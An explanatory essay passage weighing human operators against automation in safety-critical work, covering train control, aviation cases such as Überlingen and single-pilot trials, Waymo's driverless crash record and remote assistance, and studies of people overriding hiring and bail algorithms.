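The evidence that positive train control works is weaker than the evidence for automatic braking in cars. The NTSB lists 154 accidents from 1969 to 2019 that the system would have prevented, or about three a year. Investigators judged each accident afterwards, so the figure is an estimate of the benefit, not a measured fall in accidents. The estimate is probably good for causes such as speeding, because a computer programmed with the speed limit can brake every time. But it leaves out accidents that the new equipment might cause and accidents that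 the NTSB never investigated.

A fall in these accidents would be hard to detect. Railways switched on the system line by line over several years, and the whole country had only about three such accidents a year, so a year or two without one on a single line would be little evidence of a fall.

The cost affects whether designers should remove more human error in this way. If the system prevents three such accidents a year for 30 years, preventing each one costs about $167 million, excluding maintenance. Eliminating one kind of error can be worth less than somewhat reducing a more common kind.

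### A machine as a backup

None of these devices replaces the operator. The pilot still flies the F-16, the driver still steers, and the train still has a crew. A fall in accidents therefore measures how much better a person does with the machine than without it, not how well the machine would do alone.

The difference can be large. In the invented example used earlier, the operator had 3 accidents per million operations, and the machine recovered from 60% of disturbances but caused 0.5 accidents of its own. If the machine works as a backup and prevents 60% of the operator's 3 accidents, 1.2 remain, and the 0.5 that the machine causes bring the total to 1.7.

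| Who does the task | Accidents per million operations |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 3 |
| Operator with the machine as backup | 1.7 |
| Machine alone | 4.5 |

Adding the machine cut accidents from 3 to 1.7, but removing the operator would then raise them to 4.5, so the drop is not evidence that the machine is better than the operator. This calculation holds only if the machine catches the operator's mistakes as reliably as it handles other disturbances, and if the operator doesn't become less careful because of it. Bainbridge's argument about lost skill is a reason to doubt the second condition. But an emergency brake that acts for two seconds once in several years leaves the operator plenty of practice, so her argument applies less to it than to an autopilot that flies for hours.

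The devices also deal with accidents that engineers already understood well. Pilots had been flying into mountains and drivers had been hitting the car in front for decades before anyone automated a response. As with NASA's thrust-only landing software, good results on such accidents give little indication of how a machine would handle a disturbance nobody had described. Driverless taxis are a better test of that because they have no driver on board to handle any other situation.

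### When the operator is absent or is the danger

A human operator provides no resilience when unconscious or intent on crashing. On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The copilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet, over the French Alps. The captain tried to break down the door, and the terrain warning sounded, but the Airbus A320 hit a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

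All the aircraft's equipment worked. The autopilot carried out the instructions it was given, the door reinforced against hijackers kept the captain out, and the warning system alerted only the person who had created the danger. The case is awkward for the resilience view because one person deliberately created the danger, and a safety barrier defeated the captain's attempt to adapt.

A system like the F-16's might have pulled the aircraft up, but pilots can override that system, and one intent on crashing presumably would. To stop him, designers would have to take the override away from every pilot, including one whose aircraft was acting on a faulty sensor. The Lion Air captain, who countered his aircraft's software more than 20 times, needed more power to overrule it. Deliberate crashes are rare, so whether removing the override would save lives depends on how often the system would be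 wrong.

Automation can take over more easily from a pilot who has collapsed, because nobody is left to disagree with it. The American electronics company Garmin makes a system for this called Autoland, which chooses an airport, broadcasts its plan by radio, flies the approach and stops the aircraft on the runway. It made its first landing in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, in a Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers.

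The automated radio calls reported "pilot incapacitation", but neither pilot was incapacitated, according to the operator's account in Particle.news' *Garmin Autoland Executes First Real‑World Emergency Landing on King Air in Colorado*. The aircraft had suddenly lost cabin pressure, at 23,000 feet according to Flying's *Garmin’s Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland switched itself on. They could have switched it off, but they chose to leave it on and watch it because conditions were complicated.

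The landing is good evidence that the system can bring an aircraft down safely outside a test. The two pilots were conscious and might well have landed the aircraft themselves, so it is not a clear case of a machine saving people whose pilot could no longer fly. The system was in effect wrong about the crew's condition, but this did no harm because its response was cautious and the pilots could have taken over. One landing also can't show how often the system would succeed.

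### Who decides when a person and a machine disagree

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft get too close, their systems exchange signals so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend.

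The Tupolev's system told its crew to climb. At almost the same time, a Swiss air traffic controller told them to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, while the Boeing's crew followed their own system, which had also told them to descend. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The official German investigators concluded that there would have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS, according to a passage quoted in MiGFlug's *Überlingen*. The Tupolev crew did not obey it, but the rules they had were unclear. The pilots' guide to TCAS called it a backup to air traffic control, which a reasonable pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. Albright (2012) points out in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules required pilots to follow TCAS, while the international rules did not cover the matter. The investigators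 criticised Skyguide, the controller's employer, more widely than anyone else, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

Regulators had a warning before Überlingen, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board nearly collided in January 2001 after a trainee controller contradicted the TCAS instructions to one of them. Japanese investigators asked for a clear international rule in a report published 11 days after Überlingen. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization ruled that TCAS instructions take precedence over a controller's.

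Überlingen is a strong example against leaving such decisions to an operator's judgement. TCAS has to base each aircraft's manoeuvre on an assumption about what the other will do. A crew that departs from its instruction, even for a sensible reason, makes the other crew's correct response dangerous. The flexibility valued in the resilience view is a drawback when two crews have to make opposite moves within seconds and can't consult each other.

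The rule works because TCAS has a narrow task and usually has better information than the crew about the other aircraft's next move. The same rule would be bad for the 737 MAX's MCAS software, which acted on a faulty sensor. Designers therefore have to decide in advance, for each task, whether the person or the machine has final authority, and tell the operators. At Überlingen, two crews had to decide this themselves in under a minute, and they decided differently.

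## Tests of flying airliners with fewer pilots

Terrain warnings and TCAS support a crew without making it smaller, but aircraft manufacturers have proposed flying large airliners with fewer pilots. European regulators commissioned research on the idea before deciding whether to allow it. Doing the research first is unusual, because evidence about removing operators is usually gathered after they have gone.

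Manufacturers brought two proposals to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In the first, one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other rests, and the two work together for take-off and landing. In the second, one pilot flies the whole way. European rules currently require two pilots on commercial flights in jets and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats.

The first proposal extends an existing airline practice, in which one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. The proposal would leave one pilot alone for about two and a half hours, with the autopilot on throughout. The aim is to reduce the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights, which often carry relief pilots. Extra pilots helped in several of the celebrated recoveries, so a smaller crew would also mean fewer people to help in an emergency.

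### How the European project assessed the risks

The Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre ran the project with the German Aerospace Center and other partners. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) compares what a two-pilot crew does in about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine failure, with what one pilot could do alone. The comparison draws on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

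They don't estimate accident rates. For many of the situations, they ask what would take over the second pilot's role, but they often can't answer because the manufacturers did not give them details of the planned systems. This leaves almost no data on the machine for the accounting described earlier.

### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, describe an experiment in Munich in September 2024. Nine crews each flew two long-haul scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit and the copilot flew alone. Once called, the captain came back within a few minutes but was not supposed to help until 15 minutes after the call, to imitate the grogginess of someone who has just woken up. (None of the captains had slept. They waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar.)

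In one scenario, a passenger felt dizzy, lost consciousness, seemed to recover and then became critically ill, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most likely place to land. Copilots flying alone gave mental demand a median rating of 3 out of 10. In the other scenario, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. The median rating while flying alone was 7.9, with two copilots giving the maximum of 10, and it fell only to 6.8 after the captains resumed their duties. All nine copilots switched off the correct pumps.

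One copilot chose to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport there had closed. Another accidentally disconnected the autopilot just after the first hydraulic failure, and re-engaged it when an alarm sounded. In eight of the 18 runs, the copilot chose a diversion airport before the captain was allowed to take part, and four of those crews later switched to a different one.

A second pilot might have prevented some of these mistakes, but no crew flew the scenarios with two pilots throughout, so there is no basis for comparison. Two pilots also miss things. With both hydraulic systems down, three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations. This ruled out the nearby airports and pointed them to London, about an hour further away. The researchers couldn't tell whether the crews left it out on purpose, but the captains were back in the cockpit before the final choice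 of airport.

The workload ratings may be too low, because five of the nine captains in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one started helping before the 15 minutes were up. The runs also stopped once the crew had decided where to land, so nobody tested the landings.

### Woken for an engine fire

In the other experiment, one pilot actually slept. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes five crews who arrived at an A320 simulator in Braunschweig at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. From 6:30 the captain flew alone while the copilot slept in his seat, with electrodes on his face to record his sleep.

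For two crews, the rest period lasted the planned two and a half hours, and the simulated engine fire came 40 minutes later, when both pilots were awake. For the other three, news that their destination had closed cut the rest period short after 67 minutes, and the fire came three minutes later.

| Average minutes after the fire began | Rest cut short (3 crews) | Rest completed (2 crews) |
|---|---|---|
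| Fire button pushed | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Second extinguisher released | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Warning cleared | 6.1 | 2.3 |

The crews whose rest was cut short took the urgent steps almost as quickly. Most of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes to clear the warning, a step that is not urgent. But one of the three copilots did not think he was fit to act, and his captain had to do both jobs.

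This was a fairly gentle test of grogginess. The team had sleep recordings for two of the three copilots, who had slept for 38 minutes on average and woken from light sleep. Grogginess also tends to affect accuracy more than speed, and the experiment mainly measured speed.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep at the controls. However, they had started the day short of sleep and weren't allowed caffeine, so they might have been just as tired with a colleague awake beside them. The researchers had wanted ten crews to fly both versions but found only five in ten months, perhaps partly because the subject is politically sensitive among pilots.

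An earlier NASA study, *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations* (Bailey et al., 2017), did compare full two-pilot crews with reduced crews and single pilots. It used a motion simulator and covered both normal flight and system failures. Single pilots had a significantly higher workload than two-pilot crews, and pilots rated safety and their own performance as worse, but they coped with every failure in every crew arrangement. The study used a present-day cockpit designed for two pilots, so it doesn't show how one pilot would manage in a cockpit designed for one.

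### What the second pilot provides

Someone or something has to notice if a pilot collapses. In a 1971 study cited in the European project's final report, pilots took 90 seconds on average, and up to four minutes, to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Cameras and eye trackers cannot yet detect as wide a range of problems as another pilot can. Software that looks for unusual inputs has little data during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for long periods. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that is slower, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

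Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*, cite American data from the 1980s on pilot incapacitation. On scheduled airline flights, a pilot was incapacitated 51 times, and the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely every time. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases and 32 deaths, all in single-pilot operations. The contrast is a strong argument for some kind of backup, although accident files might leave out lone pilots who recovered in time. The data don't compare a second pilot with an automated backup, because those aircraft had nothing like Garmin's Autoland.

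A second pilot also cross-checks the first one's decisions and actions. Software could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for the rest. The copilot who chose Lisbon discovered his mistake while explaining his plan to the captain, so a colleague can help just by listening. (One of the study's suggestions is that a lone pilot explain the problem aloud to a rubber duck.)

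The resting pilot is not an immediate replacement, because grogginess can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes after waking. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. A sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time.

Pilots also need toilet breaks. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, which is shorter than the time one pilot is scheduled to fly alone. A pilot who can't wait has to hand the aircraft over to someone who may still be half asleep.

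### Not demonstrated, or less safe?

In their final report, Rutten and colleagues conclude that "an equivalent level of safety" cannot currently be demonstrated for flying with one pilot during the cruise. EASA specifies that today's cockpits are the reference for this finding. The finding is weaker than a claim that such flights would be less safe, and it is partly due to the manufacturers not disclosing some information.

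Some findings point towards more danger. For example, the researchers expect that incapacitation would be detected later, and nothing yet replaces the lost cross-checks. But the proposal also gives pilots more chances to sleep, which might make them more alert for the landing. In the A320 experiment, one copilot was less tired than his captain after the rest and another was not. Nobody has estimated whether the gain in alertness would outweigh the losses.

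No simulator experiment could have demonstrated equal safety directly. If *n* flights pass without a fatal accident, one can be 95% confident only that the risk per flight is below about 3/*n*. The risk on a passenger jet is about 2 in 10 million, so showing that a new arrangement is at least that safe would take

3 ÷ 0.0000002 = 15 million flights

without a single fatal accident. Researchers therefore have to argue indirectly, from how people and equipment handle particular problems. Requiring a demonstration favours the existing arrangement, which is reasonable given its record. But a regulator that applies this rule would also turn down a new arrangement that was slightly safer if nobody could prove it.

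### One pilot for the whole flight

The second proposal is much harder to make safe. The report on single-pilot flights covers several replacements for the missing pilot. One is a trained member of the cabin crew, who would have to be on every flight and stay in practice. Another is someone on the ground, who could watch several flights at once but would depend on a secure radio link, and might be bored for hours and then suddenly overloaded.

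Automation is the remaining option. Close to the ground, 90 seconds is too long to take to notice that the pilot has collapsed. The aircraft would have to detect it almost immediately and then land by itself, so Rutten and colleagues conclude that in practice it must be capable of autonomous flight. The pilot would mostly monitor the aircraft and make decisions when something unforeseen happened, which is the leftover job Bainbridge described. An airliner that was safe with one pilot would therefore be nearly able to fly without one, and the reason to keep the pilot would be to handle unusual emergencies.

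Many small aircraft already fly with one pilot, including some Cessna Citation business jets. Regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because a crash kills fewer people. But in September 2026 the United States decided to end the exemptions that let one pilot fly older Citations that otherwise require two.

### Who wants fewer pilots

Manufacturers argue that cockpits are already automated enough that, with some new systems and training, one pilot could handle long stretches of the cruise. They would profit from selling such aircraft, and they hold much of the information needed to judge the aircraft. Airbus has listed design aims such as managing drowsiness, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break, but the researchers had no details of how it would achieve them.

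According to the final report, airlines are unlikely to save money by using fewer pilots on long flights unless regulators let pilots who rest during the cruise work longer shifts. The report found no sign that regulators planned to do so. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried that, under such a rule, a flight might be legal only if the planned rest took place. A copilot who woke the captain early could then force a diversion, and that risk would discourage copilots from calling for help.

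Pilots' unions are campaigning to keep two pilots in the cockpit. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper by the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), went to the UN's civil aviation agency in August 2025. It quotes the European conclusion accurately but also calls the risks "beyond tolerable levels", which the European project did not establish. It compares automation with two "well rested" pilots, although tired crews are one of the problems the proposal is meant to address. The unions have an interest in protecting their members' jobs as well as their lives. Their claim that the proposal is mainly about money and doesn't solve an existing safety problem is better supported.

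EASA has now turned to improving two-pilot cockpits. It describes a future "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce workload, monitor whether pilots are alert or incapacitated, and protect against security threats. A lone pilot behind a locked door could deliberately crash the plane, as the Germanwings copilot did. The agency will consider smaller crews only if the new technology proves beneficial in normal two-pilot flights.

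This order lets testers measure part of what the machine can do before anyone removes a pilot. An alertness monitor could run on ordinary flights while both pilots independently recorded any signs of impairment in each other. In the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague, probably including severe tiredness, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. If that is roughly right, 100,000 hours would provide about 200 cases for checking whether the monitor also detected the impairment. The same flights would show how often it gave false alarms. Sudden collapses are far too rare to test this way.

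## Driverless taxis as a test of removing the operator

Waymo runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities, on streets where people also drive. Car crashes are common enough that researchers can compare total crash rates with and without a human driver, whereas measuring the accident rate of airliners with one pilot would take millions of flights. This comparison doesn't require separate figures for how many crashes each kind of driver causes and prevents, which most of the other evidence lacks.

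### Crashes per million miles

By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest around San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo publishes its crash rates beside estimates for human drivers. Both sets of figures include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
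|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1,023. For serious injuries and deaths, the numbers are roughly 3 and 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, so even if the human figure is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious injuries and deaths is about 85% to 99%.

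The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the taxis operate. Waymo leaves out freeways and counts only passenger vehicles. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, since crowded districts have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate, because about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo does not correct the other outcomes for underreporting, so it may slightly understate its advantage on them.

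Kusano and colleagues, who developed much of this method at Waymo, published their latest peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction they found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The newer data show the same pattern. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes of this kind, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, and 2 involving no other road user, compared with an expected 72. Front-to-rear crashes were only 48% lower, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

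### An outside count

Waymo chose these methods, so an outside check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides one. It was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which had estimated in 2020 that automated cars might avoid only about a third of crashes.

Companies had to report even trivial incidents to the federal government, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. People usually report only more serious incidents to the police. To make the two kinds of reports comparable, the researchers read descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 involving several companies' automated cars, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no driver.

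Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles, which gives 1.28 crashes per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million in the same urban areas and years, again excluding freeways. The reduction is:

1 − 1.28 ÷ 4.06 = 0.68, or 68%

The 95% confidence interval is 60% to 75%. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix and San Francisco than the human drivers did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city only changes the reduction to 67%.

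In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, Waymos hit the vehicle ahead twice, and other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 13 times. Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle ahead was 91% below the human rate. By comparison, automatic emergency braking reduces the rate for human drivers by about half.

The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco. Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate there at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Their figure does not correct for unreported crashes and covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's benchmark fits the question better because it is weighted towards the streets where its taxis drive, though a critic could suspect the company of choosing it because it is flattering. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its chosen benchmark and 47% below the lower one.

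### Too few miles to judge deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers had 4,895 in 222 billion miles, or about one every 45 million miles. At that rate, they would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's distance and would have none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record is only weak evidence that it has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

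At the same human rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant if Waymo's cars had been in only one, but its significance would be in doubt if they had been in two. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because it considers the mileage too low. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so the total is probably no more than three.

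The expected figure of six may also be too high. Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the institute's study happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives mostly on slow streets, human drivers would also kill fewer people per mile on those streets than they do on average.

Waymo has tried to address the shortage of data by reconstructing fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulating its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation includes only crashes that people had, so it omits any that only an automated car would have.

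### Objections to the comparison

The mileage figures all come from Waymo, which lets anyone download them along with a list of crashes that can be checked against federal records. NHTSA can act against a company that leaves crashes out. But a rival, Cruise, did not fully report a 2023 crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian, and it stopped driverless operation that October. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that Teoh and colleagues thought a person might have reported, and nobody can calculate a rate from them because Cruise did not publish its mileage. The good results therefore come from a company that has survived and chooses to publish. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that American companies still don't have to report their mileage.

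Insurance claims are a check that doesn't depend on the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers, and property damage claims were 88% less frequent. The reductions were still 90% and 86% compared with people driving the newest cars, so modern safety equipment explains little of the difference.

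An empty taxi also has nobody inside to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to show that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. In the institute's study, 25 of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 with someone on board. So the injury figures exaggerate how well the software drives. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which they deploy have fallen about as much as crashes with injuries. This makes it unlikely that empty seats explain most of the reduction in injuries.

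The human benchmark includes drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers. It is the right comparison for predicting what happens when taxis like these replace average driving, but it can't show that the software drives better than an alert, sober person. Nobody knows how many miles alert, sober people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo's benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day. Awan (2026), in *Waymo research*, reports that a journal has accepted two more Waymo studies on how time and location affect crash rates.

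Waymo's cities have hardly any snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand, so the results can't be applied to snowy cities or country roads. Waymo also keeps changing the software, so the crash record partly reflects versions no longer in use. This problem is limited because about a third of the mileage dates from the first half of 2026.

### The people who answer the cars' questions

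A driverless Waymo can still get help from a person. The NTSB defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. In remote driving, by contrast, that person controls the steering and brakes. Waymo's agents respond to requests from the car while its software keeps driving. They see live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*.

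A remote agent takes at least a few seconds to answer a car's request for help, which is too slow to stop the car from hitting someone who steps off the kerb. The low crash rate must therefore be mostly due to the software. Agents help when the car has stopped or can safely wait and its software can't identify something it has detected. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely.

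How many agents a fleet needs depends on how often its cars request help. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds to answer. Nine agents could keep up if the requests arrived evenly. If something made every car send ten requests an hour, the company would need 84. In December 2025, a reporter whose article appears on techyes could find no figures for how many agents Waymo had available, although a German inspection company had recently audited and passed the programme.

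### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes a statement in which Waymo acknowledged that the backlog caused delays that added to the congestion. Stanford CIS noted that some stranded taxis were blocking others, which is hard to sort out if the company's system handles each car separately.

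Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The distinction is useful, though the software did generate the questions. Human drivers also make mistakes at dark traffic signals, but each decides alone when to go, so a thousand of them don't end up waiting for the same few people.

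The company told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. That should help in the next one, but Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the worse possibility of an earthquake or fire in which hundreds of stopped taxis obstruct the streets. Crash rates would leave out most of this harm, because they include a stopped taxi only if something hits it, not if it delays an ambulance.

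### School buses

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo in Georgia didn't stop properly for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo found that its software could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then drive on. It updated the software on 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked Waymo to suspend service near schools. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company refused, saying its cars were now better than human drivers around buses.

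By mid-January the district had confirmed 24 violations, the latest of them after both the update and the recall, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that none of the incidents involved a collision.

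The case of 12 January suggests that people make this mistake as well as machines. An empty Waymo met a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road, and it was the first vehicle to stop. Its system sent a query to an agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives these details but does not yet give a probable cause.

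Human error explains only part of this incident. The software had stopped the car for the right reason, and an agent told it to continue. But Waymo's engineers had designed the car to ask the agent, and to accept an answer that contradicted the flashing lights in front of it. The agent had the kind of leftover job that Bainbridge described, and had not been watching the road when the question arrived.

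No one knows whether Waymo's taxis illegally pass stopped school buses less often than human drivers do. A comparison would require counting every stopped bus that each group met, including those they stopped for correctly. Cameras on the buses already record the violations, so a school district could probably count the correct stops too.

### Closed freeways

Temporary changes to the road have caused similar problems. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo vehicles drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In another incident, one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. California called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard" and banned it (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its cities. It had also paused them in May after similar incidents, and resumed them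 in late July after making corrections.

There were no injuries or collisions. The crash figures cover only surface streets, so the ban doesn't contradict them, but it is a reason not to apply them to freeways, where a taxi driving into a closure at speed could kill road workers.

### What moved out of the car

For ordinary driving on mapped city streets, this record strongly supports the hazard view. The driverless taxis had far fewer crashes than human drivers, and the largest reductions were in crashes that a driver's lapse can easily cause, such as pulling out in front of another car or leaving the road. Human drivers' adaptability seems unlikely to have prevented more crashes than their mistakes caused, at least on these streets and compared with this software.

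Situations that the software can't interpret give the resilience view more support. People still handle some of these situations, but they now work in support centres and engineering teams. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, who objects to calling the cars autonomous because so many people work behind the scenes.

A driver who notices a closed lane can go round it immediately, whereas Waymo's engineers needed weeks or months to change how its cars respond, and their first corrections for school buses and construction zones were not enough. A correction that works reaches thousands of cars at once, but a fault in the software can also affect all of them.

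The crash rates cover the cars and these remote staff together, so they don't measure how much safety the staff add. Waymo could measure this fairly easily. Each time a car sent a help request, the software could record what the car would have done without a reply, and reviewers could later judge both that choice and the staff member's. A record from 12 January would show whether the car would have kept waiting for the bus if nobody had replied.

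## Studies of people overriding algorithms

The remote agent who sent a Waymo past a school bus in Austin in effect overruled a machine that had stopped correctly. In hiring, bail and child protection, people overrule algorithms so often that researchers can study thousands of cases. An override here is a person's decision to depart from an algorithm's recommendation. Researchers have records of the recommendation and the decision, but they cannot observe what would have happened if the person had decided differently, such as how long a rejected applicant would have stayed in the job or whether a defendant held in jail would have turned up in court.

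In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies and found that statistical rules predicted at least as well as clinicians in nearly all of them. This doesn't settle whether people should be able to override such rules, because someone who predicts worse than a rule could still improve on it by overriding it only when it is wrong.

### Hiring managers and a job test

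Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that used an online test to fill low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could hire anyone, though their companies encouraged them to consider the rating. The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed, because the companies paid for weeks of training and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

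The test contained useful information. Workplaces adopted it at different times, and after they did, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

The researchers measured overrides by counting each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better colour, then dividing by the largest possible number of such exceptions. If four greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one of each, the yellow goes ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. Hiring both yellows ahead of all four greens would have made eight, so the exception rate is 3/8, or 38%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

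The researchers inferred the value of these exceptions by comparing managers. Those who overruled the test more often made worse hires. Among managers at the same workplace with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) went with hires who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had overruled the test only when they knew something it had missed, those who did so more often should have made better hires.

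A second test came closer to the counterfactual by looking at applicants whom a manager had passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Greens passed over for a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows passed over for a red stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed only 4% longer, which could be due to chance. The comparison is slightly unfair to the managers because it leaves out passed-over applicants who were never hired, and who may have been weaker.

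A more serious gap is that the study's data don't include job offers. A manager who hired a yellow after every green had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues repeated the analysis using only groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where managers are less likely to run out of greens, and got similar results. They also found no sign that managers were choosing more productive workers who would leave sooner, although they had output figures for only about a quarter of the workers.

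These managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Their record is weak evidence about pilots or surgeons, who usually see the results of their decisions quickly.

### Bail judges

By law, judges in one large American city were supposed to release most defendants before trial and detain only those likely to miss court or commit another crime. They received a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, based on a risk score. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 of these cases, which 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

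A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct, however good or bad her predictions are. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. The effect of her discretion is

ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

where M is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again. A positive ΔM means that her overrides made things worse.

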